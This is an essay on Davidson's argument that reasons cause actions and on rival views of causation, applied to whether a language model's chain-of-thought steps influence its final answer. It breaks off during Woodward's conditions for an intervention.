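# Reasons as Causes: Davidson's Account of Action and Whether Chain-of-Thought Steps Steer What a Language Model Writes Next

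## Reasons, causes and how a reasoning model writes

In the philosophy of action, causalism is the view that explaining what someone did by giving their reason is a kind of causal explanation. Donald Davidson defended it in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", when many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013) say in *Reasons, actions, and the will* that Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning this consensus, so thoroughly that philosophers now often regard causalism as obviously true.

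A similar question has since come up about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Many of them write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and it reads much like a person's, full of sentences of the form "this is so, therefore that". Researchers can partly test whether the "this" influenced the "that", because they can stop a model halfway, change a sentence and let it continue, which nobody can do with a person.

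### Three kinds of reason

Jess goes to the hospital, where her father is in intensive care. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* and, with a few additions, illustrates all three things philosophers mean by "a reason".

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. Jess's father is gravely ill and would be glad of company. This counts in favour of her visiting him, and it would count just as much if she stayed at home. Other reasons can outweigh a normative reason. If Jess has a heavy cold that she might pass on to people on the ward, she also has a reason not to visit, and what she ought to do depends on which reason is stronger.

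A motivating reason is a consideration that a person takes to favour an act and that she acts on. If Jess visits her father because he is in intensive care, her motivating reason and the normative one coincide. But she might instead go because a rich uncle will be at the bedside and will notice her devotion. Her father's illness would still favour the visit, and she would know that, but she would not be acting on it.

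An explanatory reason is a fact that helps someone else understand why Jess went. Perhaps she always goes on Tuesdays, or she is a dutiful daughter. Either fact could explain the visit, even if she didn't consider it when deciding to go.

A motivating reason normally explains the act as well, but motivating and explanatory reasons can differ when the person is mistaken. Suppose the hospital sent Jess's father home an hour ago and nobody told her. Nothing now favours the trip. She still sets out on the ground that her father is in intensive care, but that is false, and most philosophers hold that a falsehood cannot explain anything. The fact that she *believes* he is there explains the trip. Philosophers disagree about whether she acted for a false reason or for something that only looked to her like a reason.

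For most of the later twentieth century, philosophers did not distinguish motivating reasons from explanatory ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they took both to be states of mind, such as beliefs and desires, and Davidson's paper is the standard source for this view. Many recent writers would say instead that Jess's motivating reason is something about her father, and that her state of mind is part of what explains her action.

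### The view around 1960

When Davidson wrote, philosophers who had learned from Ludwig Wittgenstein commonly held that giving a reason makes an act intelligible but does not name its cause. Part of their case was that we know reasons and causes in different ways. *Two Orders of Things* (Queloz, 2017) reconstructs Wittgenstein's scattered remarks on the subject. He observed that a claim about the cause of an act is a hypothesis, based on having seen similar acts follow similar conditions. Jess can say why she went to the hospital without any such observations, and if she is sincere and not deceiving herself, her answer normally settles what her reason was.

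Gilbert Ryle took a different approach in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against volitions, the inner acts of will that supposedly set the muscles going and so make a movement voluntary. If a volition is itself voluntary, it needs an earlier volition behind it, and so on without end. If it is not, it is hard to see how it could make the movement voluntary. Ryle instead compared motives to the brittleness of a glass. We can explain why a glass broke by citing the event that caused it, such as a stone hitting it, or by saying that the glass was brittle, which reports no event and only describes how the glass would behave if something hit it hard. Ryle held that motives explain actions in the second way. When a man passes his neighbour the salt from politeness, his politeness is just his inclination to do that sort of thing. His action also has a cause, but an ordinary one, such as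 hearing the neighbour ask.

The comparison is vulnerable to an old objection that Alvarez (2015) discusses in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*. A person can act from vanity once without being vain, in which case the motive on that occasion cannot be a standing tendency. Alvarez nonetheless accepts that the person need not have felt a pang of vanity before acting.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. That sense is hard to specify, because "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a "why?" question, even though being startled was not a reason for acting. Anscombe's approach draws on the questions people ask one another, and O'Brien calls it strikingly social in *Actions and questions*.

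The most famous argument of the period is in A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961). Melden held that a cause and its effect must each be intelligible without the other, as one can understand what a spark is without mentioning the fire it starts. An act of will fails this test because one cannot identify it without saying what it was a will to do. Melden concluded that the tie between an act of will and its effect is logical and therefore cannot be causal. One of Melden's examples is a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. On this view, "to signal a turn" redescribes the raising of the arm as a signal, which makes the movement intelligible to an onlooker without citing an earlier event that caused it.

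These writers did not form a single school. Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, complains that Davidson lumped them together and lost some useful distinctions. R. S. Peters denied that a person's own reasons are causes but explained behaviour causally by motives and other factors. Ryle, as the salt example shows, did not object to actions having causes. They shared a suspicion of any attempt to explain human conduct on the model of physics. Several of their books came out in one series with red covers, and Davidson later wrote of a "neo-Wittgensteinian current of small red books". His reply to them was that a person may have several good reasons for an act but do it for only one of them, and that this reason is the one that causes the act.

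### How a language model produces text

A language model takes text and computes what is likely to come next. Suppose someone asks it whether a train that leaves at 14:10 and takes 55 minutes will arrive before 15:00.

The text first has to become numbers. A fixed procedure cuts it into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be three or four. The model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it can read and write, often has a hundred thousand or more. The model looks up a list of typically thousands of numbers for each token in the question and passes that list through a stack of layers that each change it. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Ordinary users never see them, but anyone running the model on their own machines can record them or overwrite some of them partway through.

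In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, the model scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from each token in proportion to its weight. It does this many times in every layer with different scores, so one set of scores may pick up the departure time and another the phrase "before three o'clock". In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

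At the end of the stack, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, while a high one spreads it more evenly. The program then samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. If "No" has a probability of 0.90 and "Yes" 0.08, then over many runs from the same text the next token will be "Yes" about 8% of the time.

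The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after it. A long answer is this loop repeated thousands of times. In ordinary generation the model cannot go back and erase a token. If sampling picks an unlikely "Yes", the model computes the probabilities for every later token from text that includes that "Yes".

Given the same model at the same settings, the text so far determines the probabilities for the next token, and chance enters only when the model samples a token. Activations from earlier positions do feed into later ones through attention, but the model computed those activations from the tokens up to that point. Every earlier token is available to the computation, but the model may give a sentence almost no weight, or take in information from it that makes no difference to the token it writes.

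### The thinking block

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. People first got models to write it by instructing them to work through a problem step by step. Developers now train models to produce it unasked, largely by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that preceded correct answers more probable. Because the program checks only the answer, it does not establish that the answer came from the reasoning before it.

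Models with this training are called reasoning models, and their output usually has two parts, a thinking block and an answer. A special marker opens the thinking block, which contains the chain of thought. For the train, the model might write that 14:10 plus 50 minutes is 15:00. It might then add that the journey takes five minutes longer than that, so the train arrives at 15:05. Each of these is a reasoning step, which researchers often treat as one sentence. A special symbol called the end-of-thinking token closes the block, and the model then gives its answer, which is no. Many chatbots hide the block from the user or show only a summary.

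Thinking and answering are less separate than the layout suggests. The same network writes both, one token at a time, and the thinking block is part of the preceding text when it writes the answer. The end-of-thinking token is an ordinary vocabulary entry with some probability at every position. That probability is tiny in the middle of a sum and presumably much larger after "so the train arrives at 15:05". The model stops reasoning when this token is sampled, unless the operator has set a limit that ends the block sooner.

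A good reason stated next to a decision may justify the decision without having helped to produce it, which would make it a post-hoc rationalisation. Jess says that she went to the hospital because her father was in intensive care, but she may have been going anyway, since it was Tuesday. Similarly, a model writes that the train arrives at 15:05 and then answers "no", but "no" may have been the likely answer before the model mentioned the arrival time.

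## Davidson's argument that the reason for an action is its cause

Davidson came to the subject through Dan Bennett, a student whose dissertation he was supervising at Stanford and who had spent a year in England with Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire, another philosopher of action. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, report that Davidson was thinking about this dissertation when he decided that the orthodox view rested on a mistake. Philosophers had noticed real peculiarities in how reasons explain actions, and had wrongly concluded that the explanation could not be causal. An invitation to speak at the 1963 meeting of the American Philosophical Association led to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, left the text almost unchanged but added an introduction that retracts parts of it.

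Davidson opens by asking how a reason is related to an action when the reason explains why the person did it. He calls such an explanation a rationalisation, without implying pretence. He argues that rationalisation is a kind of causal explanation, and presents this as the ancient, common-sense view, which recent writers had abandoned unnecessarily.

### The primary reason

Saying that an action appealed to someone explains very little unless we also say what about it appealed to them. Davidson therefore holds that anyone who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together the primary reason.

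"Pro-attitude" covers desires and urges, as well as moral views, economic prejudices and social conventions insofar as they incline a person to act. A pro-attitude can last a lifetime, like a taste for loud company, or only a moment. A person can have one without judging that the act is worth doing. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but doesn't think it a good idea, even when he gives in to it.

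The exact condition, which Davidson labels C1, is this. Let A be something a person did, and d a description of it. R is a primary reason for A under d only if, for some property F, R consists of:

- a pro-attitude of that person towards actions that have F, and
- that person's belief that A, under the description d, has F.

People seldom state both the desire and the belief that make up a reason. A sailor who says she is easing the front sail because that will stop the mainsail from backing does not need to add that she wants to stop it. Someone who says "I am biting my thumb at you because I want to insult you" can likewise leave out the belief that thumb-biting insults people.

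Explanations by motive are often less specific, but Davidson thinks they also imply a primary reason. When we learn that a man cheated his son out of greed, we may not know exactly what he was after, but we know that he wanted something of a certain general sort and thought cheating would get it. Davidson makes the same point about Ryle's example of the man who boasts from vanity. Ryle may have been wrong to treat vanity as a standing tendency, but if the man boasted from vanity, he wanted admiration and believed that boasting would win it, so Ryle's account still relies on primary reasons. Even "for no reason" is consistent with Davidson's view, since someone who says this about an intentional act usually means that there was no further reason besides wanting to do it.

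Davidson's treatment of intention held up less well than the rest of this account. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, we know roughly what his primary reason is, but not whether he enjoys pleasing her or only thinks it his duty. In 1963 Davidson held that mentioning the intention just describes James's going to church more fully, and doesn't refer to a further state or event in him. By the late 1970s he thought that intending to do something was the basic notion, on which the other notions of intention depended, and that this partly undermined his earlier view.

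### One act, four descriptions

A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is at home. Davidson says that these are four descriptions of a single action.

The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch. It was not his reason for alerting the prowler, because he didn't know anyone was there. Davidson adds that it was not his reason for illuminating the room either. He may well have lit the room on purpose, but then his reason was something else, such as wanting to see where he was going. The explanation that he turned on the light because he wanted to is true but not very informative. It implies that the act was intentional and suggests that he did not do it from a sense of duty.

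A reason explains an act under a particular description, which is why C1 includes the words "under the description d". In this case, even if flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same act, the man's desire to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch, not for alerting the prowler. The phrase "under a description" comes from Anscombe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*), and several of Davidson's other tools also came from the Wittgensteinian tradition he was arguing against.

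Davidson notes that "I turned on the light" reports a particular event, which happened at a precise moment and in a particular way. "I wanted to turn on the light" does not refer to that event, despite its wording, because any of an indefinitely large number of acts would have satisfied the want, with either hand and a second earlier or later. The want can also exist when no such act follows. The two sentences are therefore logically independent, which is why Davidson can use one to explain the other.

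### The argument from "because"

C1 describes how a reason justifies an act in the eyes of the person who does it. Lepore and Ludwig lay this out as a short piece of reasoning, which for the man at the switch would go as follows. This act is one of turning on the light. Acts of turning on the light are desirable, in so far as they turn on the light. So this act is desirable, in so far as it turns on the light. The conclusion is weak, and Davidson himself calls this sort of justification "somewhat anaemic". It says only that there was something to be said for the act from the agent's point of view, which is true even of drinking the paint. (He later dropped the idea that the reasoning is deductive, because it left no room for someone who acts against their own best judgement.)

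Most of Davidson's opponents could have accepted this much. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, observes that many of them would simply have stopped here, because they thought that C1, or something like it, was all there was to explaining an action. Davidson thought that it left out something essential. His argument has these steps:

1. A person can have a reason for an act, and do the act, without doing it for that reason.
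2. In such a case the pro-attitude and the belief are both present, and they justify the act just as well as they would if the person had acted on them. Justification therefore does not separate the reason someone acted on from the reasons they merely had.
3. When we explain an act by a reason, we mean that the person did it *because* they had the reason. An account of such explanations has to say what this "because" adds.
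4. Causation would supply what is missing. The reason the person acted on caused the act, and the others did not.
5. Nobody has offered another account that does this satisfactorily.
6. So we should accept that the reason for which a person acts is a cause of the act.

Davidson states the conclusion as C2: "A primary reason for an action is its cause."

An opponent might resist the second step by defining "justification" so that a reason justifies an act only if the person acted because of it. Davidson allows this definition but thinks it gains nothing, since it uses the word "because" without explaining it.

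The argument depends most on its fifth step. The main rival view in 1963 was that a reason explains an act by redescribing it and so placing it in a larger pattern. Davidson grants that reasons do this. When we learn why someone did something odd, we may come to understand it as the repayment of a debt or as an insult. But he denies that this rules out a cause, because we often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. If we hear that someone was injured and then that he was burned, the second description tells us what caused the injury. Davidson also denies that appealing to a pattern explains how the reason and the act are connected, since the pattern contains both. Cause and effect is a kind of pattern we already understand, and anyone who has a different kind in mind needs to say what it is.

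Davidson applies this objection to Melden's example of a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. If the pattern is that of an act done for a reason, Melden has assumed the relation he was supposed to explain. The pattern might instead consist of the circumstances: the driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising an arm is how to do it, and raises his arm. Davidson replies that all this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason. The circumstances might make the movement count as a signal, but they would not explain why he made it.

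This is an argument to the best available explanation, and Davidson does not claim it is a proof. He favors the causal account "failing a satisfactory alternative", because it alone promises to explain a connection that Hampshire had been content to call mysterious. Kietzmann describes the argument as no more than a challenge to produce a better account. Later writers call it Davidson's Challenge, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces to Alfred Mele. A good non-causal account of the "because" would take away most of the argument's force, and philosophers have since proposed several candidates.

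The conclusion also gives only a necessary condition for acting for a reason. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson's paper supports the claim that if someone acts for a reason, they have a matching pro-attitude and belief, and these cause the act. The converse does not follow, because a matching pro-attitude and belief might cause an act in some freakish way without being the reason the person did it. Davidson says in a footnote to the reprinted paper that C1 and C2 are not jointly sufficient. He had at first looked forward to completing the list of conditions, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, traces this difficulty to the structure of the 1963 account, in which justifying and causing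 are two conditions that an act can meet independently.

### Two reasons to go to Chicago

Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, gives a simple case for testing the argument. Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she goes only to meet Carol.

Both reasons satisfy C1. She wants to see Steve and believes that a trip to Chicago is a way of seeing him, and the same is true of Carol. If she is equally fond of them, the two reasons justify the trip equally well, so we can't explain why she went by comparing how well they justify it. On Davidson's view, the difference is that her wish to see Carol, together with the belief that went with it, caused her to go, while her wish to see Steve, though just as real, did not.

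This makes the claim testable, at least in imagination. Suppose we could remove Amelie's reason to see Carol and leave everything else as it was. Capraru argues that, other things being equal, she would then stay at home, even though she would still have a reason to see Steve. If we removed only her reason to see Steve, we should expect her to go as before. The test can mislead us, however. Steve might have been her fallback, so that without a reason to see Carol she would have gone to Chicago to see him instead. We might then wrongly conclude that Carol had nothing to do with the original trip.

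Davidson's argument doesn't help anyone work out why a particular person acted, and his critics have sometimes held this against him. D'Oro, in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, gives the example of an academic who accepts an invitation to a conference in Dublin. She cares about the theme, and she has always wanted to visit the city. Her partner Mark suspects that the theme is an excuse for a holiday. Telling him that her real reason is the one that caused her to go doesn't help him find out which reason that was. He still has to think about what she is like and whether she would have gone if the same conference had been in Reading.

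But Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, separates the question of how we can tell which reason someone acted on from the question of what makes it the reason they acted on. D'Oro takes the anti-causalist side, but the causalist in the dialogue states the second question clearly: what makes it true that the person acted for this reason? Davidson's argument answers this question much better than the first. Even if Mark never finds out why she went, the causalist can say that he has failed to find out which reason caused her to go.

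Capraru points out that one could believe that people's reasons always cause their actions and still think that something else, such as an accompanying intention, makes a given reason the one they acted on. So the argument from "because" works only if being the cause is what sets Amelie's reason to see Carol apart from her reason to see Steve.

### The objections Davidson answers

The second half of the paper replies to five arguments that C2 could not be true. As Kietzmann points out, these replies show at most that reasons can be causes. The case that they actually are causes still depends on the challenge.

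One objection is that beliefs and pro-attitudes are states, whereas causes are events. Davidson answers that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He accepts that some event must also have set off the collapse, and thinks we can usually find a corresponding event for an action, such as a desire arising or a person noticing something. Melden had challenged causalists to identify an event that occurs in all cases of someone raising an arm to signal, and only in those cases. Davidson replies that a driver who signals a turn has noticed the turn coming up, and that this noticing is a mental event. He admits that no single type of event precedes every intentional arm-raising, but the same is true of bridge collapses, and nobody infers that they have no causes.

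Another objection, from Melden, is that the tie between a reason and its act is logical and so cannot be causal. Davidson's main reply is that causation relates events, whereas logical connections hold between the words we use to describe them. Suppose that A caused B. Then we can describe A as "the cause of B", and "A caused B" becomes "The cause of B caused B". That sentence is true as a matter of logic, but A and B are still separate events, and A still caused B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example. Nothing counts as a sunburn unless exposure to the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still distinct. The same entry notes that Annette Baier, then writing as Annette Stoop, had made similar points in 1962.

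Davidson also doubts that the logical tie is as close as Melden supposed. "He wanted to turn on the light" and "he flipped the switch" have no obvious logical connection. One could create a connection by defining a want as a tendency to do whatever one thinks will satisfy it. Wanting would then explain acts in the way that solubility explains why sugar dissolves in water, which tells us something but is not very interesting. Davidson thinks wants are not like this, because a want also shows itself in feelings and in actions other than those it gives a reason for, and because people generally know what they want without watching what they do.

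This reply seems to me decisive against the logical argument as Melden stated it.

 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats it as exposing a fallacy.

The next objection concerns laws. Hume held that when one event causes another, events like the second always follow events like the first. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré accepted this for ordinary causes but denied that it applies to reasons. If we say that a man did something because someone threatened him, we do not imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances.

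Davidson rejects the reply that we have rough laws about how people respond to threats and could gradually improve them. What we later call *the* reason for an act was usually one consideration among many at the time. To predict the act, we would have to know how strongly each consideration would weigh against the others, and we can't learn that by refining a generalisation about a single desire.

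Davidson argues that we can know what caused something without knowing any law that would have predicted it. If I see a rock hit a window and the window break, I can be certain that the rock broke it, even if I can't say which blows will break which windows. Hume's principle is also ambiguous. It might mean that when A causes B, a law connects them under the descriptions we used, or only that some law covers the two events under some description. Davidson accepts only the weaker reading. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages, and he thinks it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one about hurricanes and catastrophes. The laws that cover actions may likewise be stated in neurological, chemical or physical terms, not in terms of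 reasons.

This lets Davidson agree with his opponents that there are no strict laws about reasons and still hold that reasons are causes. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, many commentators have complained that he takes it on faith that a law covers every case of cause and effect. Others have asked whether a person's beliefs and desires make any difference to the outcome if the laws at work are purely physical.

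Another objection, which goes back to Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, is that people know their own reasons without the repeated observations that claims about causes seem to need. In his later introduction, Davidson treats this objection and the point about laws as parts of a single argument, which he calls one of the main arguments for the doctrine he was opposing.

Davidson first denies that we are infallible about our reasons for acting. Suppose you are poisoning Charles, and you say that you are doing it to save him pain. You do want to save him pain, but you also want to be rid of him. You could then be mistaken about which wish led you to act, particularly since one is much more flattering. Davidson agrees that people usually know their reasons without evidence, and therefore without induction, but he denies that this keeps them from knowing a cause. To know that one event caused another,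 a person only needs to know that a relevant law exists, not what it is, and a single case is often enough to persuade us that there is one.

Speaks finds this incomplete, with some justification. Davidson has shown that knowing a cause without induction is not a contradiction, but he has not explained how people know, without looking for evidence, which of their own states caused what they did.

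Finally, Davidson addresses unease about the idea that actions have causes. Melden had written that someone whose desires caused their conduct would be a "helpless victim" of what went on in them. Davidson points out that Melden also held that many actions are identical with bodily movements, and that bodily movements have causes. If raising an arm is identical with the arm's movement, whatever causes the movement also causes the action, so Melden had contradicted himself.

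Davidson suspects that the worry comes from assuming that every cause needs an agent. Many causes have none, and he counts a person's own beliefs and desires among these. The assumption leads us to ask who caused my action. If I did, that must have been a further act of mine with its own cause, and so on without end. If I did not, the action seems to be something that happened to me. Davidson says that when a person's beliefs and desires cause an action and are also the reasons for it, the action is free and intentional. He gives this only a few lines in 1963. Ten years later he still held that freedom to act is a causal power, but he had concluded that nobody could define it without already using the notion of intention.

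## A cause among other causes

If Davidson is right, Jess's wish to be with her father, together with her belief that he was in intensive care, caused her to go to the hospital. But she also had to be able to walk, the buses had to be running, and she had to feel up to going out. If her parents had brought her up differently, she might not have thought of visiting. She might have stayed home despite having the same reason if any of these conditions had been different, so someone could conclude that the reason was not really the cause, or was only a small part of it.

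John Stuart Mill held a similar view about causes of every kind. He thought the real cause of an event was "the sum total of the conditions positive and negative taken together", and that we leave most of them out because they are too obvious to mention. Davidson argued against him in "Causal Relations" (1967).

### The match and the oxygen

Mill gives the example of a man who slips on a ladder, falls and dies. Davidson calls him Smith. According to Mill, the slip was not the whole cause, since people often slip on ladders and live. Smith's weight was also part of the cause, because a man as light as a feather would have come to no harm. Davidson replies that Smith weighed twelve stone (about 76 kilograms), so his fall was the fall of a twelve-stone man whether or not anyone mentions his weight. Mentioning it describes the fall more fully but doesn't add a second cause of his death.

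He treats the lighting of a match in the same way. Someone who says that the match lit because it was struck has, on Davidson's view, named the whole cause, even though the match also had to be dry, the air had to contain enough oxygen, and the blow had to be hard enough. This particular striking was a hard striking of a dry match in plenty of oxygen, so the speaker has only described the cause incompletely. A fuller description might let us deduce from laws that the match would light, but it would pick out the same event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. Jack's walking in the room and his stomping in the room may be one event, which woke Jill, but only describing it as stomping explains why she woke.

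Davidson accepts that an event can be part of a cause in a more literal sense. Others stabbed Caesar too, so Brutus's stab was only part of what killed him, however fully we describe that stab.

All this assumes that causes are events, and Davidson has an argument for that. Suppose that causation linked facts instead, so that "caused" joined the sentences "there was a short circuit" and "there was a fire", much as "and" does. Replacing either sentence with a logically equivalent one, or a name with another name for the same thing, seems harmless. Consider the class of things that are identical with themselves and such that there was a fire. This class contains everything if there was a fire and nothing if there was not, so "there was a fire" is logically equivalent to "this class is the class of all self-identical things". If Nero fiddled, we can name the same class by replacing "there was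 a fire" with "Nero fiddled" in its description. But the resulting sentence is logically equivalent to "Nero fiddled", so the short circuit would have caused Nero to fiddle. One could avoid this result by rejecting one of the two replacement rules, but Davidson thinks it much better to treat "caused" as a verb that relates two events, as "preceded" does.

Davidson's reply to Mill works better for Smith's weight than for the oxygen. Smith's weight went down with him, whereas the oxygen was in the room before anyone struck the match. "A striking in oxygen" is a true description of the event, but we can still ask what the oxygen contributed. Davidson allows for an answer at the end of the paper, where he considers sentences such as "The failure of the sprinkling system caused the fire". He suggests that "caused" sometimes means "causally explains", and that explanations relate statements, not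 events. On this view, the presence of oxygen can help to explain why the match lit without being an event that caused it.

Reasons raise a similar problem, because wanting and believing are states and can last for years without leading to anything. As with the defective bridge, some event has to trigger the action. Often that event is the onset of the state itself, as when someone sees a melon and starts wanting it. A phone call from the hospital ward at ten to four would explain why Jess left the house at four o'clock, which her lifelong fondness for her father does not.

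Davidson held that explaining an action by a reason is causal explanation, and that reasons are causes of actions. In *Anomalousness in Action*, Hornsby (1999) thinks his argument from "because" establishes the first claim, but she doubts that reasons are themselves causes of events. Mary and Jane, for example, both deliberately fail to answer a question they think is stupid. Mary keeps quiet because the question is stupid, but Jane does so because Jack is present, and she never takes part when he is. Only Mary's opinion of the question made the difference to whether she answered. That is a causal matter, yet there seems to be no event of not answering for her opinion to have caused.

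Hornsby also doubts that a single belief and desire could be the whole cause of an action. Suppose a woman wants enough light to read. She moves her finger, flips a switch and turns on a lamp, and each of these has its own explanation. To name *the* reason that caused the action, we would have to combine her desire for light with her beliefs about the lamp, the switch and her finger.

### Mackie's short circuit

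Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. On Mackie's account, they mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions which together were enough for a fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing flammable nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. Other sets of conditions could also have produced a fire, such as one that included an overturned oil stove. The short circuit was therefore an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, from the initials.

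He puts this in a formula:

$$P \text{ occurs if and only if } (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

$P$ is the fire and $A$ is the short circuit. $X$ is everything else in the short circuit's set, and $Y$ is all the other sets that would be enough for a fire. Neither $A$ nor $X$ is enough alone. When we say $A$ caused $P$ on a particular occasion, we usually imply that $A$ and $X$ were both present and that no set without $A$ was complete.

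Jess's reason fits the formula. $X$ would include her ability to walk, the buses and her mood, while $Y$ would include a habit of going on Tuesdays, or the chance of impressing a rich uncle. Her reason can be a cause even though it needed $X$, just as the short circuit was a cause even though it needed inflammable material. David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) mentions that philosophers had improved on Hume by, among other things, allowing a cause to be one indispensable part of the situation that the effect follows.

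Mackie stresses that we can know that $A$ was a cause without being able to say what $X$ and $Y$ contain. This matters for reasons, because nobody could list everything $X$ and $Y$ contain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Davidson's truism that a man who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. Davidson contrasts this with the law for a body falling in a vacuum, because we can check beforehand whether that law's condition holds but not whether another desire will override the man's desire for an omelette.

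Davidson objected to Mackie's treatment of the fire. A different short circuit or an oil stove might have started *a* fire in the house, but not *this* one, so it is unclear how they bear on whether the short circuit was necessary for it. The disagreement seems smaller than this objection suggests, because Mackie's letters can stand for kinds of event and condition, while Davidson's causes are particular events of those kinds.

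### Choosing what to call the cause

The inflammable material was also an INUS condition, but the experts would not normally say that it caused the fire. Mackie explains this with the idea of a causal field, the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. For example, a dose of radiation may be the cause if we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it can't be the cause if we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not.

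Hart and Honoré, whose point about laws Davidson answered in 1963, looked for the principles that people and courts use to single out a cause. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes their view that a cause is normally either a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances. When a house burns down, the arsonist's act is a cause and the oxygen a mere condition, but oxygen could be the cause of a fire in a laboratory built to exclude it. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. A peasant may blame a famine on drought, while an international food agency blames the government for failing to build up reserves. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, reports that both principles have support from experimental psychology.

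Lipton thinks that abnormality is the wrong test, and his counterexamples include reasons. If Jones changes jobs to earn more money, the wish for more money is as ordinary as a motive can be, and it is still why he changed jobs. Most reasons are like this, so a rule that demoted ordinary factors to mere conditions would demote most reasons as well. (Hart and Honoré would count Jones's move as a voluntary act, but that makes it a possible cause of later events and doesn't help with what caused the move.)

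Lipton proposes instead that a cause has to make the effect significantly more likely and mark a difference between what happened and some contrasting case the questioner has in mind. If someone asks why he went to see the musical *Candide*, "I was in the mood for a musical" is a fair answer. It doesn't explain why he chose *Candide* over *Anything Goes*, which is also a musical. Jess went to the hospital and not to work because of her father, but that doesn't explain why she went today and not yesterday, when he was just as ill. The answer may be that she had a cold yesterday. Which cause we name depends partly on the question, but the question can't turn something that played no part in the trip into a cause of it.

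In ordinary talk, a later cause can sometimes displace an earlier one. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are about to die out, another man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not. Lipton agrees that intervening events can have this effect but thinks they apply the idea too widely. If someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open and a boy tricks a visitor into stepping into it, we would blame the boy, but leaving the shaft open may still be a cause of the injury because it made the injury more likely.

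### Triggers and what sets them up

Upbringing shapes what a person does without being an event just before the act. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before its effect, which regularly follows it. A structuring cause makes that kind of trigger produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. If a call from the ward sends Jess out of the house, the call is the trigger. Her upbringing helps explain why such a call sends her to the hospital rather than to the pub.

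Dretske uses the distinction to argue that facts about what a mental state represents can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger it. Nerve signals would trigger the movement of Jess's legs, and the fact that one of her brain states represents her father as ill would help to explain why that state leads to those signals. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common criticism that this approach explains why states of a certain type cause movements of a certain type, but not how a state's content matters on each particular occasion. Davidson's claim is also about particular occasions, since he holds that Jess's reason caused this trip. A structuring cause can't replace the reason in that role, though it may explain how the reason came to have its power.

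### Changing only the reason

A more practical approach is to ask what would happen if someone changed only the supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why nothing else should change. A falling barometer goes with an approaching storm because low air pressure causes both. If we move the needle by hand, the weather stays the same, so the needle does not cause the storm. But someone who set the needle to match the air pressure would still find that low readings went with storms, and might conclude that the needle caused them.

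To rule out such cases, the philosopher James Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention. Suppose we want to know whether $X$ causes $Y$. Then:

- the intervention alone must determine $X$, cutting it off from its usual causes;
- it must not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$, as a drug trial does when patients recover because someone gave them a pill and not because of what was in it;
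- nothing that influences $Y$ by another route may bring the intervention about;
- the other causes of $Y$ must stay as they were, apart from any that lie between $X$ and $Y$.

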